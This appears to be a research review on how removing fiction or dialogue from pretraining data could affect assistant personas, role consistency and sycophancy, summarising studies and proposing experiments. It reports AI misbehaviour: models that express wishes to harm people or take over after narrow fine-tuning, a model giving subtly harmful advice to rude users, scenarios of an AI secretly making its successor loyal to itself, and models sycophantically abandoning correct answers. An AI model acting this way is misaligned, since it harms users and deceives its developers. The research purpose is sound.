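P(k | x) is the probability the model assigns to the character beforehand, and P(y | x, k) is the probability that such a character would give that answer. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model initially assigns 98% probability to an honest programmer and 2% to a malicious one. The honest programmer would leave a particular security hole 1% of the time and the malicious one 50% of the time. A single training example with that hole raises the malicious programmer's probability to about 50%. Marks and colleagues consider this strict form somewhat too strong, but it explains how narrow training could change a model's whole character.

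Training on a narrow task can change a model's persona more broadly. When Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, it began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. The effect disappeared when users in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, since fulfilling such a request doesn't imply malice. Another model, trained to use archaic bird names, stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s.

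These results would be more convincing if someone had predicted them. If the insecure code had left the model's character unchanged, a supporter of the account could have replied that most insecure code comes from careless programmers. The result with the bird names is harder to explain away, because hardly anyone alive uses those names.

Assistants also behave in ways that developers probably didn't train for. Claude has referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips, a standard example in writing about AI takeover.

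Studies of models' internal activity are more relevant to fiction. Miles Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that strengthens when narrow training makes the model broadly malicious. Adjusting this pattern made the model more or less malicious. The same pattern is active when the model processes pretraining documents that quote morally questionable characters. Christina Lu and colleagues found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's activations with the Assistant at one end, close to helpful human professionals. The axis already exists in base models. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) similarly reports that a probe can detect emotion as accurately in base models as in instruction-tuned ones.

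Marks and colleagues warn that current tools may be better at finding patterns left over from pretraining than patterns that post-training created. That would make this evidence look stronger than it is.

### Doubts about the account

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. In one experiment, a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip will decide between a task it likes (heads) and one it dislikes (tails), and the user's message breaks off just before the result. Claude completed the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the experiment, the base model typically gave the two results about equal probability. Since Claude was completing the user's words, either the Assistant's preferences influenced how it wrote another character or those preferences belonged to the model as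 a whole.

Further post-training could also weaken the link with pretraining. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that no training text contains a real superintelligent AI, so reinforcement learning that produced one would have to move the model beyond any character it could have selected. It accepts the account as roughly true for now, and its objection is about future systems.

*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* argues against treating the Assistant as just another character. A model playing John F. Kennedy can't sign a cheque or call his wife, but a model playing an AI assistant does have the users, tools and files that an assistant would have. Training in which a model acts and sees the results should therefore favour the Assistant. If that is right, part of the default character would survive however much fiction was removed from the pretraining data, because this training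 would keep reinforcing it.

A more philosophical alternative, *Fictionalism about Personas*, holds that personas are fictional characters a model generates, not minds that it simulates or has. Whether this is right makes little difference to what a model would lose if it were trained without novels.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking for and giving advice. In 100 of the stories, the helper starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The fine-tuned model did the same in 16% of conversations where the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice to 0.9% of rude users.

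The researchers think this may conflict with the persona selection model, because all the characters were human. A story about a spiteful neighbour ought to teach a model something about spiteful neighbours, and an author who writes one isn't necessarily spiteful. The result fits the third premise, that the Assistant inherits traits from other characters, but it suggests that the Assistant continues to inherit them after it already exists.

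A model can also pick up traits that appear in the narration but not in a character's dialogue. In another set of stories, the helper gives good advice about spreadsheets while the narration hints at dislike through body language, such as fingers pausing over the keyboard. A model trained on these stories became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks.

The Assistant picked up habits more from some characters than from others. When helpful characters often mentioned bees and dismissive ones often mentioned crows, the Assistant mostly picked up the habit of mentioning bees. A model instructed to be dismissive picked up more from the dismissive characters. The Assistant also picked up more from characters at prestigious universities such as Yale than from otherwise identical characters at less prestigious ones.

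A novel in a pretraining collection would have a much weaker effect than these stories, which averaged 500 to 1,000 words, repeated the same types of character thousands of times, and came at the very end of training. However, the preference for similar characters suggests that stories about competent, helpful people might affect an assistant most. The assistant may pick up these characters' bad habits more readily than a murderer's.

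### Predictions for a model without fictional characters

If post-training is viewed as Bayesian updating over possible characters, pretraining text sets each character's prior probability. Removing novels lowers the prior for characters found mainly in novels. If a character's prior falls almost to zero, a modest number of post-training examples is unlikely to be enough to select it. The remaining text still includes real people, such as bloggers, politicians, interview subjects and strangers who answer practical questions, and between them they have nearly every ordinary trait.

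Removing fiction should change the default assistant persona little, because the persona most resembles helpful professionals, who write a lot of non-fiction and appear in even more. Removing dialogue should affect it more, because forums and interviews show such people answering questions, as the assistant does.

Removing fiction and dialogue should most weaken a model's portrayal of characters with no real counterpart, such as ghosts and talking animals. The model could still learn about them from reviews and encyclopedias, but it would have few examples of how they speak. Villains are an intermediate case. Court reports describe what swindlers did, and some swindlers write memoirs, but a novel can show a swindler's lies alongside his private thoughts for 300 pages.

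The effect on AI characters is harder to predict because removing fiction would remove friendly robots as well as murderous AIs such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Marks and colleagues point out that some traits developers want in an assistant, such as comfort with being switched off, are rare in fiction anyway.

These predictions depend on how much text a model needs to learn a trait. If a few hundred examples are enough, the remaining text will contain enough examples of nearly every trait.

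### How early persona vectors form

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for persona vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor in 17 versions of OLMo 3 7B saved at different points in its training.

Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers had them continue a text. For evil, the text described a man named Alex who wants to cause harm and then began a sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". In a contrasting version, Alex is kind. Another language model scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers kept only those that passed on both. They then averaged the activations at one layer of the network and subtracted:

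v = h̄₊ − h̄₋,

where h̄₊ is the average over the evil continuations and h̄₋ is the average over the kind ones.

To apply the vector, they added it to the model's activations, h, while the model wrote answers to new, neutral prompts:

h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖.

Dividing v by its length, ‖v‖, leaves only its direction. μ is the typical size of the activations at that layer, so a strength of c = 0.5 would push them by half their usual size. Activations grow or shrink during training, so without this scaling the same push might be overwhelming in one version of the model and negligible in another. If the vector represents evil, answers written with the push should score higher for evil than answers written without it.

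Usable trait vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 12 billion tokens. They may form even earlier, since the method can't find them until a model writes coherently. The evil vector was close to full strength by about 12 billion tokens, but the humorous vector had barely emerged by the end of pretraining, perhaps because jokes demand more skill.

Vectors from these early versions still worked on the finished assistant, although the direction had changed considerably by the end of pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final pretraining ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Post-training changed the strength of the vectors' effects but didn't eliminate them. Fine-tuning on example answers weakened only the impolite vector, while preference training weakened the evil and sycophantic ones. This supports the view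 that post-training adjusts traits the model already has.

The researchers repeated the work on Apertus 8B, the Swiss model whose developers honoured opt-outs. All the vectors were present in its earliest available version, but that version had already completed 1.4% of pretraining, so the researchers couldn't confirm that the vectors appear as early as 0.22%. Most of the early vectors also worked on the finished Apertus assistant, but evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect.

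If a trait forms early in training, that suggests the model doesn't need much text to learn it, but the timing doesn't show which text the model learned it from. Fiction could be the source, as it could for the moral distinctions that OLMo 2 learned early, because 12 billion tokens of ordinary web text include well over a thousand novels' worth of creative writing. But they also include about a billion tokens of forum threads and comments and 2.7 billion tokens of personal blogs, where people are also cruel, rude and ingratiating.

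Moskvoretskii and colleagues also extracted the evil vector from short stories and from dialogues that the model continued. The three versions pointed in noticeably different directions, with cosine similarities below 0.5, but in eight of the nine combinations of source and test, the vector made the model significantly more evil. The model's representations of evil in stories and in conversation therefore seem to be related, which makes it more plausible that a model could learn the trait from forums and use it in fiction. This is only a small hint, however, because the experiment varied the prompts rather than the training text.

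Because the trait vectors appear early in training, a direct test would take unusually little compute. Training a seven-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes slightly less compute than one of Myntti and colleagues' runs. A researcher could train one such model with fiction and one without, extract the vectors from both, and compare when they appear and how well they work. Humour develops slowly, so testing it would need a longer run. The test would also cover only single traits, and a model that can become more humorous on demand may still be unable to play the same comic character for an hour.

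### Removing and adding text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* comes closest to an experiment that removes characters. It trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each and varied only the portrayal of AI systems in the text.

The filtered model's pretraining data was screened with a blocklist to remove general discussion of AI and negative depictions of intelligent non-human beings, such as HAL. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining text, which was replaced with repeated documents from the unflagged text. Other models trained on the natural text plus synthetic documents, at about 1% of tokens, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves either well or badly. These documents included research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries.

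The researchers gave the models questions with two options, one of them misaligned, meaning that the AI deceives people, seeks power or otherwise acts against its developers' intentions. In one question, an AI has to design its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers based some questions on articles about AI safety and used them to generate the synthetic documents. They based others on textbooks and kept these out of the synthetic documents. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. Random guessing would give 50%.

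| Training text | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions | After post-training, told to be helpful, harmless and honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 27.7 |
| Unfiltered plus bad examples | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 20.9 |
| Unfiltered plus good examples | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
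| Filtered plus good examples | 4.2 | 4.0 | 15.6 | 7.3 |

Adding good examples lowered the base model's rate on article questions by 36 points, compared with 14 for filtering. After post-training without special instructions, the good examples still lowered the rate by 22 points, compared with 4 for filtering. Similarity between the synthetic documents and the article questions can't fully explain the effect of the good examples, because the improvement was almost as large on the textbook questions.

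The bad examples made the base model slightly worse on article questions, but after post-training it did better than the unfiltered model. This resembles the finding that some 4chan data made models easier to clean up, and the researchers suggest the same explanation. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the models were much worse before post-training, at 67% to 74%, and still worse than the unfiltered model afterward, at about 45%.

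Good examples worked well at any stage. A model that received them only in the final 1% of its base training chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time after post-training, close to the 13.2% rate for the model that received them throughout. If the same were true of fiction, a developer could add a missing character late in training at low cost.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* that timing mattered much more. They inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of pretraining documents. In each comment, a character with a fixed set of values reacts to the preceding text. Some models had these comments throughout pretraining and others only in its last stage, and all then had the same post-training.

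On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, only the models trained with comments from the start chose risky actions less often than the ordinary model. Their advantage over models given comments only in the last stage grew from about 4 points at 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens to 19 points at 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. When ranking values, they also put truthfulness and justice highest, whereas the other models favoured learning and creativity. Comments in the last stage were enough, however, for models to resist attempts to trick them into giving harmful answers.

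The two studies may disagree because they trained models on different kinds of material. The synthetic documents in *Alignment Pretraining* described how AIs behave in situations much like those in the test. A model can learn such behavior late in pretraining. The comments conveyed general values that the model had to apply to new cases. If a character's values need time to develop, adding a few stories at the end of pretraining wouldn't make up for leaving novels out of the earlier data.

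*Alignment Pretraining* filtered text by topic rather than genre, removing text about AI, so it provides limited evidence about the effects of removing fiction. Its blocklist removed news reports and technical papers about AI but kept every novel without an AI in it. Creative writing makes up about 2% of web text, so even if the blocklist had removed all of it, at least three quarters of the removed text would have been something else. A developer who lost access to novels would remove stories about fictional AIs such as HAL but keep film reviews, essays and warnings about them.

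The filtered model shows what can happen when a type of character disappears from the training data. On a personality test that began by telling the model it was an AI, its answers were closer to random guessing than the unfiltered model's. It also scored higher on unpleasant traits such as narcissism, probably because it had learned little about how an AI should behave. But on the misalignment questions, filtering moved the model away from 50%, so this gap in learning can't explain all of the effects of filtering. A model trained without fiction might similarly learn little about how pirates behave but still answer that they shouldn't steal.

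The researchers also tried using fiction to add good examples. One set contained 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. Another had 28,872 shorter stories about a virtuous being with an unfamiliar name. Both reduced misaligned choices much less than the targeted documents did. The researchers suggest that stories use many tokens on plot and scenery, and that a small model may not be able to apply a story's lesson to a very different situation, such as designing its successor. The targeted documents also covered the same situations as the questions, so the comparison doesn't show that fiction is generally a poor way to teach character.

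All these results come from multiple-choice questions and one training run per condition. They measure a model's single prediction of what an AI would choose, so they can't show whether the model would keep making the same kind of choice through a long conversation.

### What it means to stay in character

Character consistency means keeping the same traits, knowledge and voice over a long exchange. Suppose a user asks a model to play Inês, a retired ferry captain in Lisbon in 1955 who is blunt and distrusts doctors. Sixty messages later, she should still be blunt, know about tides but not smartphones, and speak in the same voice.

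A consistent character must respond the same way to the same kind of situation, but its behaviour can vary between situations. Minder and colleagues define a persona by characteristics that persist across everything one speaker writes, and note that a person can be formal at work and casual with friends without becoming somebody else. For example, Inês can be gentle at a funeral, but she shouldn't become gentle just because the user has been polite for an hour.

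Staying in a role is a different ability from having a stable default character. If a model playing Inês gradually turns into a courteous assistant who recommends seeing a doctor, it has kept its default character but failed at the role. A base model may have no default character but still voice Inês well. Removing novels could therefore make an assistant worse at role-play while leaving its default character unchanged or even more stable.

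A persona's knowledge can become inconsistent in ways that are hard to notice. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, every answer is honest and in character, but the user is talking to two characters. A test that judges each reply on its own would not detect the switch.

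Some failures have little to do with character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that the equation was correct, answered that it wasn't, and then apologised and reversed its answer. Marks and colleagues suspect that the model was combining two incompatible ideas of the Assistant, one knowledgeable and one that tends to answer "No" to simple arithmetic questions. Repeating a single word many times can also make an assistant drop its character and produce text that resembles its pretraining data.

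*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) distinguishes consistency within a conversation from consistency across conversations. A chatbot that is cheerful all morning with one user and gloomy all afternoon with another is consistent within each conversation but not across them. Consistency within a conversation matters most for role-play, but users of a default assistant need both kinds.

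### How researchers measure it

Current methods each measure part of persona consistency. Personality questionnaires, like the one in *Alignment Pretraining*, measure traits with thousands of multiple-choice questions, but the model answers each question separately. It could answer all of them as a brave and honest captain and still drop the role by the tenth message of a conversation.

Preferences show character consistency in more detail. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) gave 15 character descriptions to Gemma 3 27B and had each character choose between tasks from a set of 500. It then calculated how much each character valued every task and compared the results with the default Assistant's. A researcher could take the same measurement early and late in a conversation. If Inês's preferences move towards the Assistant's, the model is losing her character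 even if it still mentions boats.

Post-training complicates such comparisons because it can strengthen a model's response to a character description overall while weakening its response to part of it. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) examines how 57 persona attributes affect a model's answers on three tasks. In OLMo 3, fine-tuning on example answers strengthened the effect for 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and task, but it weakened the effect of gender on all three tasks.

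Testing whether a model stays in character requires a long conversation. In its sabotage tests, *Story Imprinting* used one language model to play the user over several turns and another to judge the transcript. The same method could test Inês, with a simulated user who flatters her, contradicts her and asks about her phone. Researchers can also track a model's position on the Assistant Axis during the conversation. Lu and colleagues found that emotional conversations, among others, made models drift away from the Assistant's usual position and behave less like the Assistant.

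### Testing a model without fiction or dialogue

A useful score has to reward characters for being different from one another as well as for staying the same. A model that makes every character equally bland would be perfectly stable. One solution is to have judges rate several characters on the same trait at several points in a conversation and calculate

consistency = B / (B + W),

where B is the variance between the characters' average ratings and W is the average variance of each character's ratings over time.

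Suppose judges rate Inês's bluntness at 90, 88 and 86 out of 100 at three points, and a tactful nurse's at 10, 12 and 14. The score is almost 1. If Inês falls from 90 to 70 to 50 while the nurse rises from 10 to 30 to 50, the score is 0.6. If both hover around 50 throughout, it is close to 0. (The ratings are invented.)

Each model in the two-by-two design should play three kinds of character: those common in non-fiction, such as nurses and ferry captains; those found mainly in fiction, such as ghosts and scheming viziers; and the default assistant. A model trained without novels should be able to play the first kind if real people are an adequate substitute for fictional ones. It should do worse on the second, and the default assistant should change least. If the model does equally badly on all three, it has probably lost something more general than knowledge of particular characters.

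Novels may also help a model learn to use long texts, so removing them could make it lose track of a character simply because the conversation is long. Every test conversation should therefore include a few plain facts unrelated to the character, such as a delivery address, and the model should have to recall them at the end. If it remembers the address but doesn't stay in character as Inês, the problem is with maintaining the character rather than using long texts.

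To test whether a character's knowledge stays consistent, a simulated user should ask about things the character must know, things she can't know, and things she has already told the user. To test voice, a judge can try to match unlabeled replies to the characters who gave them. Removing dialogue will probably affect voice most, because narration contains few examples of how a person sounds from one reply to the next.

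Models small enough for an affordable first experiment may not hold a sensible conversation for 60 messages, but a simpler test can be run on a base model, before any post-training. The researcher gives the model the first part of a new story or transcript and compares the probability it assigns to a character's real next line with the probability it assigns to a line by another character in the same scene. Both lines should fit the topic, so that the model has to recognise the speaker. Repeating the test with more and more of the earlier text shows whether the model uses what it has learned about the character.

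The effect on finished assistants could depend on the post-training data. Minder and colleagues found that the benefits of their pretraining comments shrank when the post-training conversations didn't match the character in the comments. If the post-training examples contain only a polite assistant, a model that learned many characters in pretraining may end up looking the same as one that learned few. A researcher should therefore post-train each model twice, once on ordinary assistant conversations and once with role-play added, and check whether the role-play examples close the gap between the models.

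## Effects on sycophancy

Sycophancy differs from the other three outcomes because much of it may come from post-training, which would limit how much removing dialogue from the pretraining data could change it. Researchers disagree about how much pretraining contributes. Many blame preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and train it towards the preferred one, but two studies from late 2026 find that some kinds of sycophancy are already present in base models. Part of the disagreement arises because different studies use "sycophancy" to mean different habits.

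### Gap and push

The usual measure of sycophancy is how often a model drops a correct answer after a user suggests a wrong one. This rate depends on both how much the suggestion influences the model and how strongly the model already favoured its own answer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) separated the two using multiple-choice questions in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They gave a model each question twice, once alone and once after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and recorded the probability it assigned to each letter.

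The gap is the lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one:

gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer).

The push is how much of that lead the suggestion takes away:

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it.

A model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose the right answer is C and a user suggests B to a base model and to an assistant (the probabilities are invented):

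| | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of C and B before | 0.50 and 0.25 | 0.95 and 0.01 |
| Gap before | 0.69 | 4.55 |
| Probability of C and B after | 0.36 and 0.40 | 0.70 and 0.25 |
| Gap after | −0.11 | 1.03 |
| Push | 0.80 | 3.52 |
| Answer after the suggestion | B | C |

The suggestion moved the assistant more than four times as far as it moved the base model, but only the base model changed its answer. A researcher who counted just the changed answers would conclude that the assistant was harder to influence.

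This matters in practice because post-training makes models much firmer in their answers. Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints with seven or eight billion parameters, from five lineages (OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral), on four question sets. Post-training increased the typical lead of a model's top answer over its second by two to twenty times, while accuracy usually improved by only a few points.

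### Claims in the prompt

Every base model already gave more weight to some speakers than to others. Yao and colleagues varied who made the suggestion, how reliable that person was and how confidently they spoke. For example, a professor's statement generally swayed a model more than the same statement from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Yao and colleagues picked ten such comparisons and checked whether each went the same way in a base model and in the assistant built from it. The direction matched in 196 of 200 cases across all lineages and question sets, and post-training mostly made the differences larger.

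Part of the shift toward a suggested answer is unrelated to deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" endorses nothing, yet it produced between half and all of the shift that the professor's statement did. In base models, presenting the answer as a professor's view or the user's own added only about one unit of log-odds beyond the effect of mentioning it. This increase was two to four units in the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral assistants, but roughly the same as in the base model for assistants built on Llama 3.1.

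A model probably doesn't need forums or interviews to learn to defer to stated answers and to experts, because it could learn this from almost any text. When an answer appears in a news report or textbook, the sentences after it usually agree with it, and writers of all kinds treat professors as more reliable than strangers.

### Objections after the answer

The results are very different when the user objects after the model has answered. Yao and colleagues replied to each answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives no argument and suggests no other answer. They sorted the questions into fifths by how firmly the model had held its answer. The test worked on three of the four base models, but OLMo 2's stopped answering with a letter. On general-knowledge questions, these three abandoned almost none of their firmest correct answers and at most 20% in each of the other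 fifths, except for Qwen2.5, which abandoned more in its two least firm fifths. The released assistants abandoned more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest.

Naming an alternative made the assistants change their answers even more often. "I think the answer is B" changed between 12% and 52% of the post-trained models' correct answers when it came before the question, and between 61% and 100% when it came as a reply. The OLMo 2 assistant gave up all of its firmest answers. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model weighing evidence would keep a firmly held answer more often than a guess. Qwen2.5's assistant showed that pattern, giving up only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

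Models' tendency to give in to users in conversation seems to come mainly from post-training, though the stage responsible varies by model. Tülu 3 gave in most after supervised fine-tuning and less after preference training, whereas OLMo 2 gave in more after each stage.

### Opinions, advice and facts at each stage

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three existing tests to track sycophancy in three families of models through training. Scores are the percentage of replies that are sycophantic. In the opinion test, users describe themselves and their beliefs and then ask whether the model agrees with a related claim, so 50% is neutral. The social test uses requests for personal advice and statements that rest on doubtful assumptions, and scores whether the reply comforts the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing. In the factual test,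 someone disputes a correct answer to a maths or medical question.

| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
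| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |
| Factual | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Factual | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Factual | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, and the average change across all nine was about +0.3 points. The largest increase after supervised fine-tuning was 11.7 points, for OLMo 3 on opinions, and it came in a later stage that rewards answers developers can verify.

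The 71% to 72% for base models on opinions may come from predicting what the speaker would say next, rather than from flattery. In one item, a researcher called Mark says that he values work on interpreting models. This is followed by a question asking for an opinion on that subject, then "Answer:", which a base model may complete as Mark would. People usually agree with themselves, in memoirs and newspaper columns as much as in conversation, so removing dialogue would probably have little effect on this.

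### Why the base-model results seem to conflict

On the factual test, Yang and colleagues' base models abandoned 59% to 78% of their correct answers, more than the same models did after supervised fine-tuning. Yao and colleagues' base models mostly kept theirs. Differences between the models can't fully explain this gap, because both studies tested the Llama 3.1 8B base model. It abandoned 59% of its correct answers in Yang and colleagues' study, but no more than 20% in any fifth of the general-knowledge questions in Yao and colleagues' study.

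The objections were much stronger in the factual test. Each named a wrong answer, and some added an invented explanation or cited a nonexistent scientific paper. When Yao and colleagues' objection named an alternative, the Llama base model gave way about half the time, which is close to 59%. Half of Yang and colleagues' challenges also came before the question in a new prompt, so those challenges measure deference to a claim in the prompt, which both studies find in base models.

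The format may also have encouraged base models to change their answers. Yang and colleagues gave them a plain transcript with the words "Revised Answer:" after the user's objection, and a model that predicts text may follow that label with a different answer. Yao and colleagues used the matching assistant's chat format. They also read only a single letter, while Yang and colleagues had another model grade full written answers and counted any wrong answer, including arithmetic slips unrelated to the user's suggestion.

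The lower factual scores after supervised fine-tuning are consistent with Yao and colleagues' findings about firmness. If post-training makes models firmer, they should change fewer answers under the same pressure, even if the pressure influences them just as much.

Findings on sycophancy in base models conflict. Yao and colleagues cite work by Rifo Genadi and others in which base models with three or four billion parameters dropped about half their answers after a bare challenge. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), Gupta, Zhang and colleagues found almost no caving in four of five base models. They planted cues in the prompt, such as a suggested answer or a fake earlier reply, and counted the questions on which a model switched from the right answer to the cued one. Those four base models switched only 0.2% to 4% as often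 as the assistants trained from them. By contrast, in Yao and colleagues' single prompts, the firmer assistants switched less often than their base models. Gupta and colleagues compared total counts, so a base model that got few questions right in the chat format would also have had few correct answers to give up.

Gupta and colleagues found one exception, Qwen2.5, whose base model switched about one and a half times as often as its assistant. Its developers had used earlier assistants to filter the pretraining text and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may have contributed, though they couldn't test it. If they are right, replacing forum threads with conversations written by an assistant could make a base model more sycophantic.

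### The case for blaming preference training

The argument starts with the people who compare answers. An earlier analysis by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for its truthfulness. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens when developers train a model on a reward learned from such comparisons. If the training is gentle, then for a given question

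change in sycophancy ≈ β · p(1 − p) · (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting).

Here p is the probability that the model agreed with the user's mistake before this training, and β is the strength of the training. If agreeing gets a higher average reward than disagreeing, sycophancy rises.

Shapira and colleagues then tested how often agreeing with the user gets a higher reward than correcting them. They took questions in which the user states a false belief, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models, which stand in for human raters during training. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. The theory therefore doesn't predict that preference training always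 makes a model more sycophantic, though in their experiments a model trained on such rewards was more sycophantic than it was before that training.

The best causal evidence comes from Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They challenged OLMo 3 7B on 1,000 questions it had answered correctly, using 11 objections that didn't suggest another answer. The model abandoned its answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference training. In nearly half of its preference data, the preferred answer comes from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model is 22.5 times as sycophantic as the tiny one. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, which fell to 0.6% when the researchers swapped the labels so that the tiny model's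 answers were preferred.

Both runs used the same questions and answers, so the labels must have caused the difference. The model also can't have copied the behaviour directly, because only 11 of about 260,000 examples in the full preference data involve a user correcting a fact, and the model doesn't give in to a false objection in any of them. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers produced less than half of the increase, so the model evidently learned mainly from the contrast between the two sources.

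The effect of preference training on sycophancy depends on the source of the preference pairs. Tülu 3's official preference training slightly reduced sycophancy, but when Blank and colleagues replaced its pairs with answers from the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled. This explains much of the disagreement about which training stage causes sycophancy. On OLMo 3, Blank and colleagues measured a rise of 20 points, while Yang and colleagues measured a rise of only 3.3 points on their factual test. Yang and colleagues used stronger objections, which had already overturned 60% of the answers before preference training, so their test might have barely detected a drop in the model's resistance to mild pressure.

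Yang and colleagues' title also claims more than their experiment can support. Language models wrote most of the answers in the preference data for all three families and, in many cases, judged them, so the results provide little evidence about training on human approval. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that leading commercial models wrote many of the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning. Those commercial models had already been through preference training, and the new models may have learned their habits from these answers. In that case, sycophancy would appear during supervised fine-tuning even though preference training had originally caused it.

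### Which habits could come from dialogue

Of the sycophantic habits, giving way to an objection most obviously requires two speakers. Some people in forum threads write "you're right, I misread that", but many more just repeat themselves. Interview guests seldom abandon a position because the host looks doubtful. Fiction contains flatterers such as Mr Collins in *Pride and Prejudice*, but the novel makes him ridiculous. A model could learn from all this how people flatter and concede, and also how they refuse to, but nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

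For advice, model replies can at least be compared with human ones, because Yang and colleagues report the social test scores of human replies to the same open-ended requests. The base-model figures exclude incoherent replies, which were more than half of the total.

| Reply to a request for advice | People | Base models | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comforts or validates the user | 19% | 37–47% | 65–84% |
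| Avoids direct guidance | 19% | 37–59% | 87–90% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 63% | 91–94% | 90–96% |

People usually accept the way a question is framed, so a model could learn that habit from forums, although base models do it even more than people do. Constant reassurance and vague guidance seem much more likely to come from sample assistant replies, because human advisers are fairly blunt and the largest increases came when developers trained the models on those replies. If anything, removing forum advice might remove some useful examples of bluntness.

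Yang and colleagues also tried to trace sycophancy to particular training texts. They extracted a direction for agreeing with the user, similar to a persona vector, from each model and measured how strongly text samples activated it. Ordinary pretraining text scored below the example answers in every model family, and Reddit replies scored lower still.

That seems to show that forum text isn't a source of sycophancy, but the measurement is doubtful. For OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the highest-scoring text was a set of maths problems about people such as Mr Johnson, who takes his three children swimming. Solving a word problem isn't sycophantic, so the direction may partly reflect a cheerful style or the presence of named people. Yang and colleagues warn that the Reddit replies may score low because their style differs from that of model-written text.

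Neither their study nor Yao and colleagues' can show what dialogue contributes, because neither varies the register of the pretraining text. Both compare stages of training, and every base model they tested had been trained on a broad mixture of text. A habit that appears at one stage can also depend on text from an earlier one. Supervised fine-tuning may need few examples to teach a model to apologise and change its answer because the model has already learned from forums how people concede a point. Without that background, the model might need many more examples, or it might learn just as easily.

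### Predictions for a model trained without dialogue

Suppose a researcher trains one model with dialogue and one without, then gives both the same post-training. The competing explanations predict different results:

| Main source of sycophancy | Base models | Finished assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue in pretraining | The model without dialogue agrees and gives way less | The difference remains |
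| Pretraining text in general | Both defer to claims in the prompt about equally | Still about equal |
| Example answers | Little difference | Both become much more sycophantic during supervised fine-tuning |
| Preference training | Little difference | Both change mainly during preference training, in a direction that depends on the pairs |

Yao and colleagues' results support the second row for claims in the prompt and the last two rows for objections in conversation. Yang and colleagues favour pretraining and example answers as explanations, but they don't single out dialogue within pretraining. On present evidence, removing dialogue would probably change a finished assistant's sycophancy only slightly, because deference to claims doesn't seem to depend on dialogue and post-training strengthens most other sycophantic habits.

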